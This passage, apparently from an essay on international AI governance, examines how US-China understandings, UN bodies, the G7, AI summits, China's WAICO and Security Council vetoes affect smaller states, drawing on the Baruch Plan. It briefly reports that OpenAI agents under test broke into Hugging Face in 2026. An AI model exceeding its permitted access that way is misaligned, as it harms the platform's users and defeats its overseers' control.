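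Lovett and Pettit reply that the impossibility argument fails. They distinguish three ways people can have power together. Consumers move prices without meaning to, as a mere multitude. People who join a boycott act together on purpose, but only for a limited aim, so they form a team with what they call an episodic will. A corporation is a group agent. It has procedures for forming judgements, keeping steady aims and coordinating its members' work, so it can decide about situations its founders did not foresee. Teams and group agents can each be actual or merely potential. Pettit had earlier answered a similar objection by separating actual coalitions from potential ones.

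These distinctions do not by themselves prove Thomas Simpson wrong, but they help explain why founding a club matters. Nearly two hundred governments could in theory act together against Uruguay, but they have no common plan for doing so and no office that could draw one up. The difficulty of getting them to agree protects Uruguay. An AI agency with a council, a staff and a register of chips would remove much of that difficulty. It could cut off a country's chip supply the day after a meeting, for a reason that had not existed a week earlier.

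Organisation also helps outsiders, because an agency can sign a promise, publish its reasons and appear before a court, which a hypothetical coalition cannot do. Smaller states should worry more about an organised coalition than a hypothetical one, but they also have a better chance of controlling it.

### The loss of a rival patron

Under a condominium, a small state can lose the choice between rival patrons, which neither vetoes nor votes replace. Suppose American AI is worth 100 to a country, Chinese AI 80, and what the country could manage alone 20. While the two suppliers compete, the country would lose at most 20 if America withdrew, because it could switch to Chinese AI. If the two agree to act together, it would lose 80 if they withdrew, so its dependence has grown fourfold even if neither power has become more hostile.

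Persia's governments spent decades using Britain and Russia against each other. They lost that option in 1907, when the two empires settled their quarrels in Asia and, without consulting the Persians, divided Persia into a Russian zone of influence, a British one and a neutral strip between them. When the United States and Britain withdrew their offers to finance the Aswan High Dam in 1956, Egypt could still turn to the Soviet Union, which later paid for much of the work. Rivalry with the Soviet Union also made the United States generous to poorer countries over Intelsat.

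Smaller states can already choose between American and Chinese AI. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Chinese models are attractive partly because they are cheap. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (García Herrero, 2026) compares a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which costs $0.14 per million tokens (pieces of text) sent to it, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which costs $5. American models' share of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, fell from about 70 percent to about 30 percent in a year. American companies still dominate the expensive end of the market, so Chinese models are not a full substitute.

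Rivalry between great powers does not always benefit smaller states. Patrons usually want something in return for their support, and a country that neither power needs cannot use their competition to get better terms. During the Cold War, the superpowers armed opposing sides in Angola and elsewhere. Competition between the United States and China also makes it hard for either to slow its AI development. A small country could sensibly give up its second supplier in exchange for a real limit on dangerous AI, provided it knew it was making that trade.

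The effect on smaller states depends largely on what the great powers agree to do. If Washington and Beijing agreed only to warn each other of accidents, smaller states could still buy AI from either. A joint ban on publishing powerful models would hurt them far more, because it would stop them from downloading models they could keep running even after falling out with both governments.

### The American and Chinese understandings of 2026

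In the autumn of 2026 the US and Chinese governments began to discuss frontier AI at the highest level. On the day Xi Jinping's talks in Washington began, Donald Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The summit still produced two new arrangements, which the White House announced in a fact sheet: regular talks on the technology's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Both governments confirmed the channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

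Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would require using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The terms he describes don't require either side to warn anyone else. By contrast, a convention adopted in 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster, requires a state to notify other countries if a nuclear accident releases radiation across its borders that may affect them. AI incidents can cross borders just as easily. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers around the world share models, and García Herrero cites the episode as evidence that the safety concerns are real. Under a purely bilateral channel, the Chinese government might learn of the next such incident well before the Kenyan government did.

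Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The firmest account of what they agreed is a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from BigGo Finance, a weaker source than Reuters, reports that Trump told NBC both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined the minimum. His words describe an attitude more than a term of agreement. A week later, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge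 of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

The leaders did not agree on global rules or settle their dispute over chips. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, says that a new American restriction on China's access to advanced chips took effect the day they met. The restriction covers data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power, so it also affects the countries that host them. Washington could impose it without any other country's agreement, and the understandings with Beijing did not protect the host countries.

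These arrangements fall well short of a condominium. The two governments wrote no rules for other countries and created no body to enforce any. In Lovett and Pettit's terms, they look more like a team with a limited purpose than a group agent. Other countries probably gain a little from the incident channel, since they too would suffer if one power mistook the other's runaway software for an attack. They would also gain from the military understanding if the two powers kept to it, but no outsider can check whether they do.

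European leaders had wanted the two powers to do more. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, endorsed a slower pace of frontier development on 16 September, and eight EU countries backed a call at the UN General Assembly for control of frontier models. García Herrero says these appeals had no effect on the Washington summit because Xi did not want to accept a ceiling while China was catching up, and Trump did not want a slowdown either. Their interests coincided, and they did not adopt a measure that many outsiders would have welcomed.

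Some commentators saw a worse danger in the meetings themselves. García Herrero foresees a "G2" that manages its own incidents, with an American club for allies and a Chinese one for the Global South. Beijing founded the World AI Cooperation Organization for the latter in July. Gideon Rachman's *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) called the meeting of Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen "Yalta 2.0", after the 1945 conference at which the victors discussed the future of other countries. Rachman found the meeting chilling, although he thought nothing significant had come of it.

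Taiwan has the most concrete reason for concern. Its factories make the advanced chips that both powers' AI plans depend on, and it was not represented when Xi pressed Trump in Shenzhen to "keep doing the right thing" about the island. Dan Wang, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told Reuters that China had already made gains on the American stance on Taiwan and the easing of the technology embargo. Two powers that bargain over many subjects at once can trade concessions whose burden falls on a third party. Giving each power a veto would not prevent this, because both would have agreed to the trade.

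## Who writes the rules: UN processes and smaller groups since 2023

Governments began trying to write wider rules for AI in 2023, well before the understandings between Washington and Beijing. They have worked either through the United Nations, where every state has a seat, or in groups small enough to agree quickly. Who drafts a text matters because most states see it only when it is ready to sign. They can accept it or stay out, but they can't remove a clause that suits the drafters better than it suits them.

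### The UN route

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), looked at seven AI initiatives from outside the UN. They included the principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the drafting of an AI treaty by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation. Only the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States) had taken part in all seven. Of the UN's 193 member states, 118, most of them in the Global South, had taken part in none.

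Leaving countries out affects what the rules cover. Okolo and Raji describe the AI strategy that the African Union released in July 2024 after consulting dozens of experts from the continent. One of its four groups of risks is environmental and covers electronic waste, carbon emissions and the threat data centres pose to water supplies. Another covers threats to African values, including the erosion of indigenous knowledge. The EU's AI Act instead sorts AI systems by degree of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. A country that adopted the European categories would not necessarily get rules about the harms it considers most serious.

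The advisory body's report helped create new institutions. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that all 193 member states adopted the Global Digital Compact in 2024, committing to cooperate more on AI, and that the General Assembly set up two bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss it. The Panel's forty members serve as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality, so the leading AI powers can't fill it with their own scientists. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Neither body deals with military AI.

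The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. The Panel presented a preliminary report containing evidence of human rights violations and of growing harm to women and children (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026). Guterres announced a child safety pledge, a network to help countries build AI expertise, and a Global Fund for AI.

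Some of this may be useful to poorer countries, but after almost three years the UN has placed no limits on anyone's AI. Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, argues that these initiatives cannot produce binding law, and notes that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty. Tony Oweke, who helped secure the Panel and the Dialogue while advising Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that member states could next reconsider the two bodies' powers in 2027 or 2028. Any state may propose a separate resolution before then.

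### The American refusal

AI dominated the UN's annual meeting of world leaders in September 2026. On 21 September the Scientific Panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling" after the break-in at Hugging Face that summer. Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, writes in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026) that the next day Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, while Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.

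On 23 September 2026 the Security Council met at France's request to hear from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments to agree on common standards for testing models and ways to verify what the models can do. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that Britain would seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20, a forum of large economies, in 2027. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to "constrain it with new global governance structure", and that the United States wanted allies and partners to share in the technology's benefits.

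The Security Council can bind every UN member, but the United States can veto its decisions, so a US objection is enough to block action there for now. Yet the United States also sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote in March 2024. Oweke expects that persuading the US government to trust the UN with more than discussion will be "an extremely uphill task".

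Without international rules, smaller states remain subject to American decisions about chips and models. Kratsios's offer to share the benefits doesn't change that, because the United States could withdraw it.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that every country should be free to choose its AI technology, and warned against forming "a petty us-vs.-them clique". Two months earlier, China had gathered 29 countries in Shanghai to found its own AI organisation.

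### The G7, the summits and the testing institutes

The G7 wrote its first AI rules in only five months. It began the Hiroshima process under Japan's presidency in May 2023, and by the end of October its members had agreed on eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Under the code, companies should test their models, report publicly on what the models can and cannot do, and share information about incidents. The members agreed quickly partly because they were all rich democracies and the code was voluntary.

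A separate series of AI summits started at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration there on the risks of frontier AI. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish safety frameworks and to define the point at which a model's risks would be intolerable. About sixty countries and organisations signed the statement of the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. More than eighty endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026.

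The summit declarations moved away from severe risks as more countries signed them. Bletchley's was mainly about the dangers of frontier models, while New Delhi's was mainly about access and development. The wider membership probably explains some of the change, since poorer countries have good reason to care about access. American politics also explains some of it, because the government that took office in January 2025 was hostile to safety rules and would have been however many countries took part.

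The summits' most practical product is a network of government institutes that test AI models. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union. The British and American institutes had already tested an Anthropic model together before its release. A test can work like a rule even if no treaty mentions it, because its designers decide what counts as safe, and a government without its own experts will probably trust their results. The network's varied membership has some influence on what is tested. In 2025 Singapore led a joint exercise that checked models' safeguards in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. China is not a member, and Kenya is the only African member.

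Smaller groups have struggled as much as the UN to make binding law. The Council of Europe opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Magliveras counts signatures from fewer than half of the eligible states, and no ratifications.

### A call from twenty states

On the day of the Scientific Panel's warning, a group of governments led by Finland and Norway asked for stronger controls. The text and the official list of signatories appear in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It has three demands:

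1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross certain thresholds of capability.

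The second demand would help countries outside the American and Chinese incident channel, since they would hear about accidents too. The third comes closest to international control as its supporters imagine it, but it is only a demand that governments "explore" the idea. It also does not specify who would set the thresholds. An institution that could raise or lower them would have considerable power over countries with their own AI industries.

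The official list of signatories has 22 names but only twenty states, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Published counts differ, and Aguirre gives 22 countries. The states are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. None of them is in Latin America or has a permanent seat on the Security Council. None hosts a leading AI developer either, so nearly everyone on the list is asking others to accept limits.

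Seven weeks later, some of the same governments tried working directly with companies. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration on 9 November with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and four people from research and civil society groups. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also promised to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format in a public repository.

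Public results would help countries that can't afford to test models themselves. But the ten companies had a role in this agreement that nearly all governments lacked. The companies also promised to follow standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. For Anthropic and OpenAI, those would most naturally be American authorities, but the US government did not sign. Neither did Google or the leading Chinese developers.

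### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is not part of the UN, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. In Shanghai the next day, he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

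The Indonesian news agency ANTARA names all 29 founders, which include China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia, Cuba and Serbia. They were a minority of those present in Shanghai, where 102 countries and international organisations sent official representatives to that week's AI conference, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Eight more countries signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

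A comparison of participant lists suggests that about three quarters of WAICO's 37 named signatories had taken part in none of the seven initiatives that the UN's advisory body examined in 2024. If so, WAICO alone has cut the number of countries outside all such groups from 118 to about 90.

Its decision-making rules are also unusually equal, since China has no veto and the other members could outvote it. Magliveras explains that the agreement creates a Secretariat and a Council, which makes the decisions and elects its own chair with regard to geographical balance. Two thirds of the members must be present for a decision, and they have to try to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 38 members, at least 26 would have to attend. If only 26 came and all voted, 18 could pass a decision, while at a full meeting 13 could block one.

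The early rules may be less equal than the later ones. WAICO will exist once three states ratify the agreement, and two of them could then hold a valid meeting. Magliveras says a single vote in favour could then carry a decision, which is right only if the other member abstains. But China and one partner could adopt the rules of procedure and the scale of contributions without the other signatories. States that ratify later could change those rules only with a two-thirds majority.

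China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and three days later the foreign ministry said China was the first to do so. An earlier Chinese project, the International Organization for Mediation in Hong Kong, moved faster. The Chinese state broadcaster CRI (2025) reported that the organization was operating within five months of its signing ceremony, by which time eight of 37 signatories had ratified.

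WAICO members will pay according to their contribution class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency, which has a special class for the least developed countries. WAICO may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. Any state may apply to join, but the Council must approve. A member can leave on a year's written notice but must still pay what it owes.

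On paper, WAICO gives a small country an equal vote and the option to leave, which Forethought's proposed AGI project would not. It also has much less power to abuse, since it deals only with civilian AI and its first priority is training and technical cooperation. Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) reports that membership will put no unnecessary restrictions on a country's AI development or on its work with third parties. This would reassure a government that wants cheap models and training, but it also makes WAICO unlikely to restrain the most dangerous AI, including China's.

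Outside experts disagree about whether the World AI Cooperation Organization will do more than provide assistance. Magliveras thinks its members could adopt binding principles without a new treaty and then bring them into UN discussions. CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, collected three other specialists' views in *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026). Michael Caster of the free expression group ARTICLE 19 expects the organisation to make China's state-centred approach seem normal, so that members promote it elsewhere. Veronika Blablová sees the organisation mainly as a way to group together what China already does with individual countries, and expects norms to spread more through Chinese models and infrastructure than through documents.

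If Blablová is right, equal votes will protect members less than they seem to. The Council could vote for a training programme or a shared data centre, but someone would still have to pay for it, and China is the member best able to do that. China also devised the project, as Magliveras points out, so the members have equal votes under a text that mostly reflects China's plan.

Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed both the WAICO agreement and the Call for Control. The two are compatible, since WAICO offers help with AI and the Call is a request for limits on it. Kenya also signed the Bletchley Declaration and belongs to the network of testing institutes, so at least one African government takes part in several of these initiatives at once. Joining several requires diplomats and technical staff, whom many poorer countries can't spare.

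### Speed, voice and reach

| Forum | Who takes part | What it can do | Time taken | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel and Dialogue | All UN members may join the Dialogue, forty experts sit on the Panel | Assess evidence and discuss it | Almost three years from advisory body to first Dialogue | A preliminary report, no rules |
| UN Security Council | Fifteen states, five with a veto | Bind every UN member | One meeting in September 2026 | No binding decision |
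| G7 Hiroshima process | Seven states and the EU | Write voluntary guidance | Five months | A code of conduct for developers |
| AI summits | 28 states and the EU at first, more than eighty signatories by 2026 | Issue declarations, collect promises from companies | Six to twelve months between summits | Declarations and the Seoul commitments |
| Network of institutes | Nine states and the EU at its first meeting | Develop and compare tests | Six months from Seoul to first meeting | Joint testing exercises |
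| Paris declaration | Six states, ten companies and four civil society signatories at its launch | Cooperate on evaluation | Seven weeks after the Call | A promised common framework |
| WAICO | 38 founding members, open to others | Run projects, align civilian rules and standards | One year from proposal to signing | An agreement that China has ratified |

One argument for small groups is that they act faster, and the record supports it. The comparison is a little unfair to the UN, because founding a permanent body takes longer than writing a voluntary code. But almost three years is a long time in AI, and dangerous models may appear before the General Assembly acts. Security is also a good reason to keep some work within a small group. An institute that finds a way to make a model help with a biological weapon should probably not send the details to 193 governments.

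Supporters also say that small groups contain the countries that can act. This was true at Bletchley, where the United States and China both signed, but not of most later groups. The twenty states behind the Call cannot stop a training run in California or Hangzhou. The Paris signatories include two leading developers, but those companies can drop a voluntary promise if their competitors refuse to make it or their own government objects. A small group is useful for controlling frontier AI only if it includes the countries that can act, and the United States has so far rejected new global governance structures in any forum.

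Universal bodies, by contrast, include small states but have little control over frontier AI. Nighat Dad, who has advised the UN on AI, told Stokel-Walker that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and the few governments hosting them. The Dialogue let 163 delegations speak, but on Pettit's account speaking does not end domination unless it gives the speakers some control. Nobody in Geneva had to change a decision because Zambia objected. Even so, the UN route lets small states do things they otherwise could not, such as vote on who sits on the Panel, propose resolutions, and read an account of the risks that neither Washington nor an AI company wrote.

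Whether a small group's rules wrong other countries depends on whom the rules restrict. If six governments and ten companies agree to test models more carefully, they restrict only themselves. Peru loses nothing by being absent and may gain safer models. But if the same group decided that only countries following its framework could buy advanced chips, Peru would be subject to rules it had no part in writing. A small group therefore needs outsiders' agreement much more for the second kind of rule than for the first, so it can quickly set rules for its own members without claiming to govern everyone.

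Governments may not keep to this division in an emergency. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically possible only after a crisis. The break-in at Hugging Face brought AI to the Security Council and caused much alarm, but it did not change the American position, so a worse crisis would presumably be needed. Governments would then be in a hurry and would probably use whatever draft was ready. Most of the detailed drafts come from a few rich countries. Smaller states that want a say in emergency rules would do well to prepare their own clauses beforehand, even if nobody seems interested in them yet.

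### Joining after the founders

Small groups often answer complaints about membership by promising to admit others later. The Hiroshima process did so quickly, when Japan launched a Friends Group in May 2024 that around fifty countries and regions joined. They could support the code of conduct and help put it into practice, but the G7 had already written it. The Call and the Paris declaration are also open to new endorsements, but with no promise that the text will be amended.

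The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime spread in this way. The Council of Europe's members drafted it with the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa, and opened it for signature in 2001. Other countries could join later if the existing parties unanimously agreed to invite them. About eighty countries are now parties, a considerable success. But India stayed out, partly because it had no role in the drafting, and Russia campaigned for a UN treaty instead, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. The original members had gained much cooperation in the meantime, but many of them liked the rival treaty less than their own.

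The Global Partnership on AI, which Canada, France and thirteen other founders launched in 2020, was more open to new members and grew to include countries such as Senegal and Serbia. When it merged with the OECD's work on AI in 2024, countries from both groups were to take part on an equal footing. Senegal thus got an equal place in later discussions, but the merged partnership was still based on the OECD's 2019 principles, which an organisation of mostly rich countries had chosen before Senegal joined.

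Early choices are hard to undo because later work builds on them. The Paris declaration cites the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments as groundwork, and its common framework is supposed to build on existing ones. By the time most countries can join, companies will have written software to run the agreed tests and inspectors will have trained on them. Replacing those tests would then be expensive, and existing members will cite that expense when a newcomer proposes a different one.

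Founding countries sometimes reopen their rules when they need something from the countries they left out, as the United States did with Intelsat. India could bargain with its large market and many engineers, and Chile with its minerals, but a country with little to offer would depend on the founders' good will when it asked for equal treatment.

Writing the renegotiation into the first agreement would be safer. The founders could set a date by which all members, old and new, would vote on the rules again with equal votes. A date alone might not be enough, since the founders could refuse every change and keep their special powers. They would have more reason to bargain if those powers, such as reserved seats or the sole right to propose amendments, expired on that date unless the wider membership renewed them. Limits on dangerous models should not expire, because failed talks would then leave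 everyone exposed to those models.

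## Great-power vetoes and who escapes enforcement

An AI agency would also need a way to deal with countries that broke its rules. The IAEA cannot impose sanctions itself. Its board reports serious breaches to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorise force, and an AI agency built on the same model would probably do the same. Enforcement would then depend on the five countries that hold vetoes there.

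### How the Council decides

The United Nations Charter gives each of the Security Council's fifteen members one vote. Procedural decisions, such as what to put on the agenda, need nine votes. All other decisions need nine votes that include those of the permanent members: Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. Read literally, this means that an abstention by a permanent member blocks a resolution, but the Council stopped reading it that way in 1946 (Felsenthal and Machover 2014, *Voting Power in the UN Security Council*). A resolution now passes if at least nine members vote for it and no permanent member votes against it.

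The General Assembly elects the Security Council's ten non-permanent members for two-year terms. If the 188 states without permanent seats took turns, each would serve about one year in nineteen. In practice, some serve often, and more than fifty have never served.

After the Second World War, the great powers said that a Security Council could not exist unless they had a veto (Hosli, Moody and colleagues, 2011, *Squaring the Circle?*). Each of the five permanent members can also block any attempt to take its veto away, because amending the United Nations Charter requires a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly and ratification by two thirds of all members, including all five permanent members.

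### Measuring voting power

Each Council member has one vote, but some members' votes decide the outcome far more often than others'. The Banzhaf index measures this in three steps. The figures come from Felsenthal and Machover and follow the Charter's literal rule, under which a permanent member's abstention counts as a veto.

1. List every combination of members that could pass a resolution. Each must contain all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected ones, which gives 848 combinations.
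2. For each member, count the combinations that would fail without it. A permanent member is necessary in all 848. An elected member is necessary only when exactly three other elected members are in favour, which happens in 84.
3. Divide each member's count by the total for all fifteen, which is 5 × 848 + 10 × 84 = 5,080. A permanent member scores 0.167 and an elected one 0.0165.

The Shapley–Shubik index instead measures how often each member turns a losing coalition into a winning one when members join one at a time, counting every possible order. An elected member does this only if it joins ninth, after all five permanent members and three elected ones, which happens in about 0.19 percent of orders. A permanent member does it in 19.6 percent, so the five together hold about 98 percent of the power, as *Induced Representations in Cooperative Games with Homogeneous Groups of Players* (2026)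 also calculates.

| Measure | Permanent member | Elected member | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | 0.196 | 0.0019 | about 105 to 1 |
| Banzhaf, abstention counts as a veto | 0.167 | 0.0165 | about 10 to 1 |
| Deegan–Packel | 0.111 | 0.044 | 2.5 to 1 |
| Banzhaf, abstention allowed | 0.104 | 0.048 | about 2 to 1 |

The Deegan–Packel index counts only winning coalitions that need every member, and it divides the credit equally within each. Abe (2026), in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games*, points out that because the indices give such different results, critics of a voting rule can quote the one that shows the widest gap, while supporters can quote the one that shows the narrowest.

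The last row of the table looks surprisingly equal, partly because Felsenthal and Machover count a permanent member as decisive only if it could change the result by moving one step, from yes to abstention or from abstention to no. By switching straight from yes to no, a permanent member could defeat every resolution that passes, while an elected member could defeat about 30 percent of them. This difference in blocking power matters more to a country facing sanctions than any of the ratios.

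The indices also leave out bargaining. Hosli and colleagues cite Kuziemko and Werker's finding that American aid to a country rises by an average of 59 percent while it sits on the Council, which suggests that elected members' votes sometimes matter. Seven elected members acting together can defeat a resolution even if all five permanent members support it, but a great power that needs only one more vote can offer aid to the poorest of them.

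### Protection for the powerful and their friends

A permanent member can use its veto to protect itself, as Russia did in February 2022 when it vetoed a resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine. It can also protect an ally, as the United States has done by vetoing resolutions critical of Israel. The number of recorded vetoes understates the veto's effect because, as Hosli and colleagues note, governments usually don't bring a proposal to a vote if they expect it to fail.

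Two nuclear cases show how much support from a veto power matters. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006, and by December the Council had imposed sanctions. Russia and China voted for them. In June 2011 the board reported Syria for secretly building what was very probably a reactor. Russia and China opposed any action, and the Council took none, even though the breach was not minor. The cases also differed in other ways, since Israel had already destroyed the Syrian building while Iran was still enriching uranium.

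A veto can also end the monitoring that enforcement depends on. From 2009 a panel of experts reported to the Council on how well countries were applying sanctions against North Korea. In March 2024 Russia, which by then was buying North Korean weapons, vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. Thirteen members had voted in favor and China had abstained. The sanctions remained in force, but the panel closed. A veto could likewise end an AI agency's inspections if they needed the Council's periodic approval.

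Rost rates the nuclear inspection system as "strained" on non-domination, partly because countries without nuclear weapons have little control over enforcement. The rating seems fair because, even if inspectors apply the same standard everywhere, five governments decide which of their findings have consequences.

### Making law for every country

The Council can also write general rules. Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, forbids all states to help terrorists and other non-state groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Each state must also pass laws against such attempts, guard dangerous materials and control exports. The Council had recently learned that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had been running a network that sold nuclear technology. A treaty would have taken years and bound only the countries that joined.

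Fifteen governments thus made law for 191 states. The permanent members negotiated the text among themselves for months before showing it to the elected members. China had them remove a reference to intercepting shipments. About fifty governments spoke at an open meeting shortly before the vote, and several, including India, questioned whether the Council should be making laws at all. All fifteen members then voted in favour.

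The resolution took away little that smaller states had a right to keep, since no country is entitled to arm terrorists. It also binds the permanent members and invites countries to help those that lack the staff or money to comply. But because it targets non-state groups, it does not restrict the five permanent members' own nuclear arsenals.

A Security Council resolution on AI could require every country to register large data centres and outlaw training powerful models without a licence. This might do a lot of good quickly. But if each government licensed its own companies, the leading American and Chinese laboratories could carry on as before, while countries like Bolivia would have to pass new criminal laws. A fairer resolution would set the same limit for licensed and unlicensed developers, but any permanent member could veto it.

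### The Baruch Plan

The United States once proposed giving up the veto to help control nuclear technology. In March 1946 a group of American advisers, whose leading thinker was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, recommended that an international body own the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. The group avoided the question of punishment, but Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the UN, made it central.

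In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch called the proposed owner the International Atomic Development Authority. The authority would also license and inspect all other nuclear work, and it alone could do research on atomic explosives, so that it would know enough to recognise cheating. Its plants and stockpiles would be spread around the world. Once the system was working and penalties were in place, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. There would be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

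The Soviet Union objected to the order of steps in Baruch's plan as well as to the loss of its veto. It wanted a ban on atomic weapons first and controls later, but the plan required it to admit inspectors and reveal its uranium deposits while the Americans still had bombs. Without a veto, a majority that usually voted with Washington could also punish it. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, said the plan violated the Charter. According to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, another Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government was not interested in the proposals. The Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb, so a better text might not have saved the plan. According to Hatz's review, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) also blames excessive secrecy and American domestic politics for the plan's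 failure.

In December the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accepted that no country should be able to veto the inspectors' daily work, which left only the veto over punishment in dispute. Time's *Atomic Age*, an article from the period, doubted that Baruch's clause removing that veto was worth the quarrel, because a country immoral enough to commit a major violation would probably refuse to be punished whatever it had signed. This is persuasive for a great power, since punishing the Soviet Union would have meant war with or without a veto, but less so for a small country with a great-power friend. The Council could have punished such a country without a war if its friend had been unable to veto the decision, so the clause might have made more difference to small states than to the Soviet Union.

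Small states played only a minor part in the debate. The commission that considered the plan consisted of the eleven states then on the Security Council and Canada. French, Dutch and Australian delegates tried to turn the discussion to technical questions, where agreement seemed more likely, but the Americans kept returning to the veto. On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, according to the *New York Herald Tribune* story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Brazil, Egypt and Mexico were among the ten, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. But the plan was never adopted because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains. The General Assembly's endorsement of a later version in 1948, by 40 votes to 6, had no effect.

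Most of the uranium in the wartime bombs came from the Belgian Congo. Belgium had no seat on the commission in 1946, and the Congolese had no government of their own to ask for one. An authority controlling the world's uranium would have taken over their most valuable mine without consulting them.

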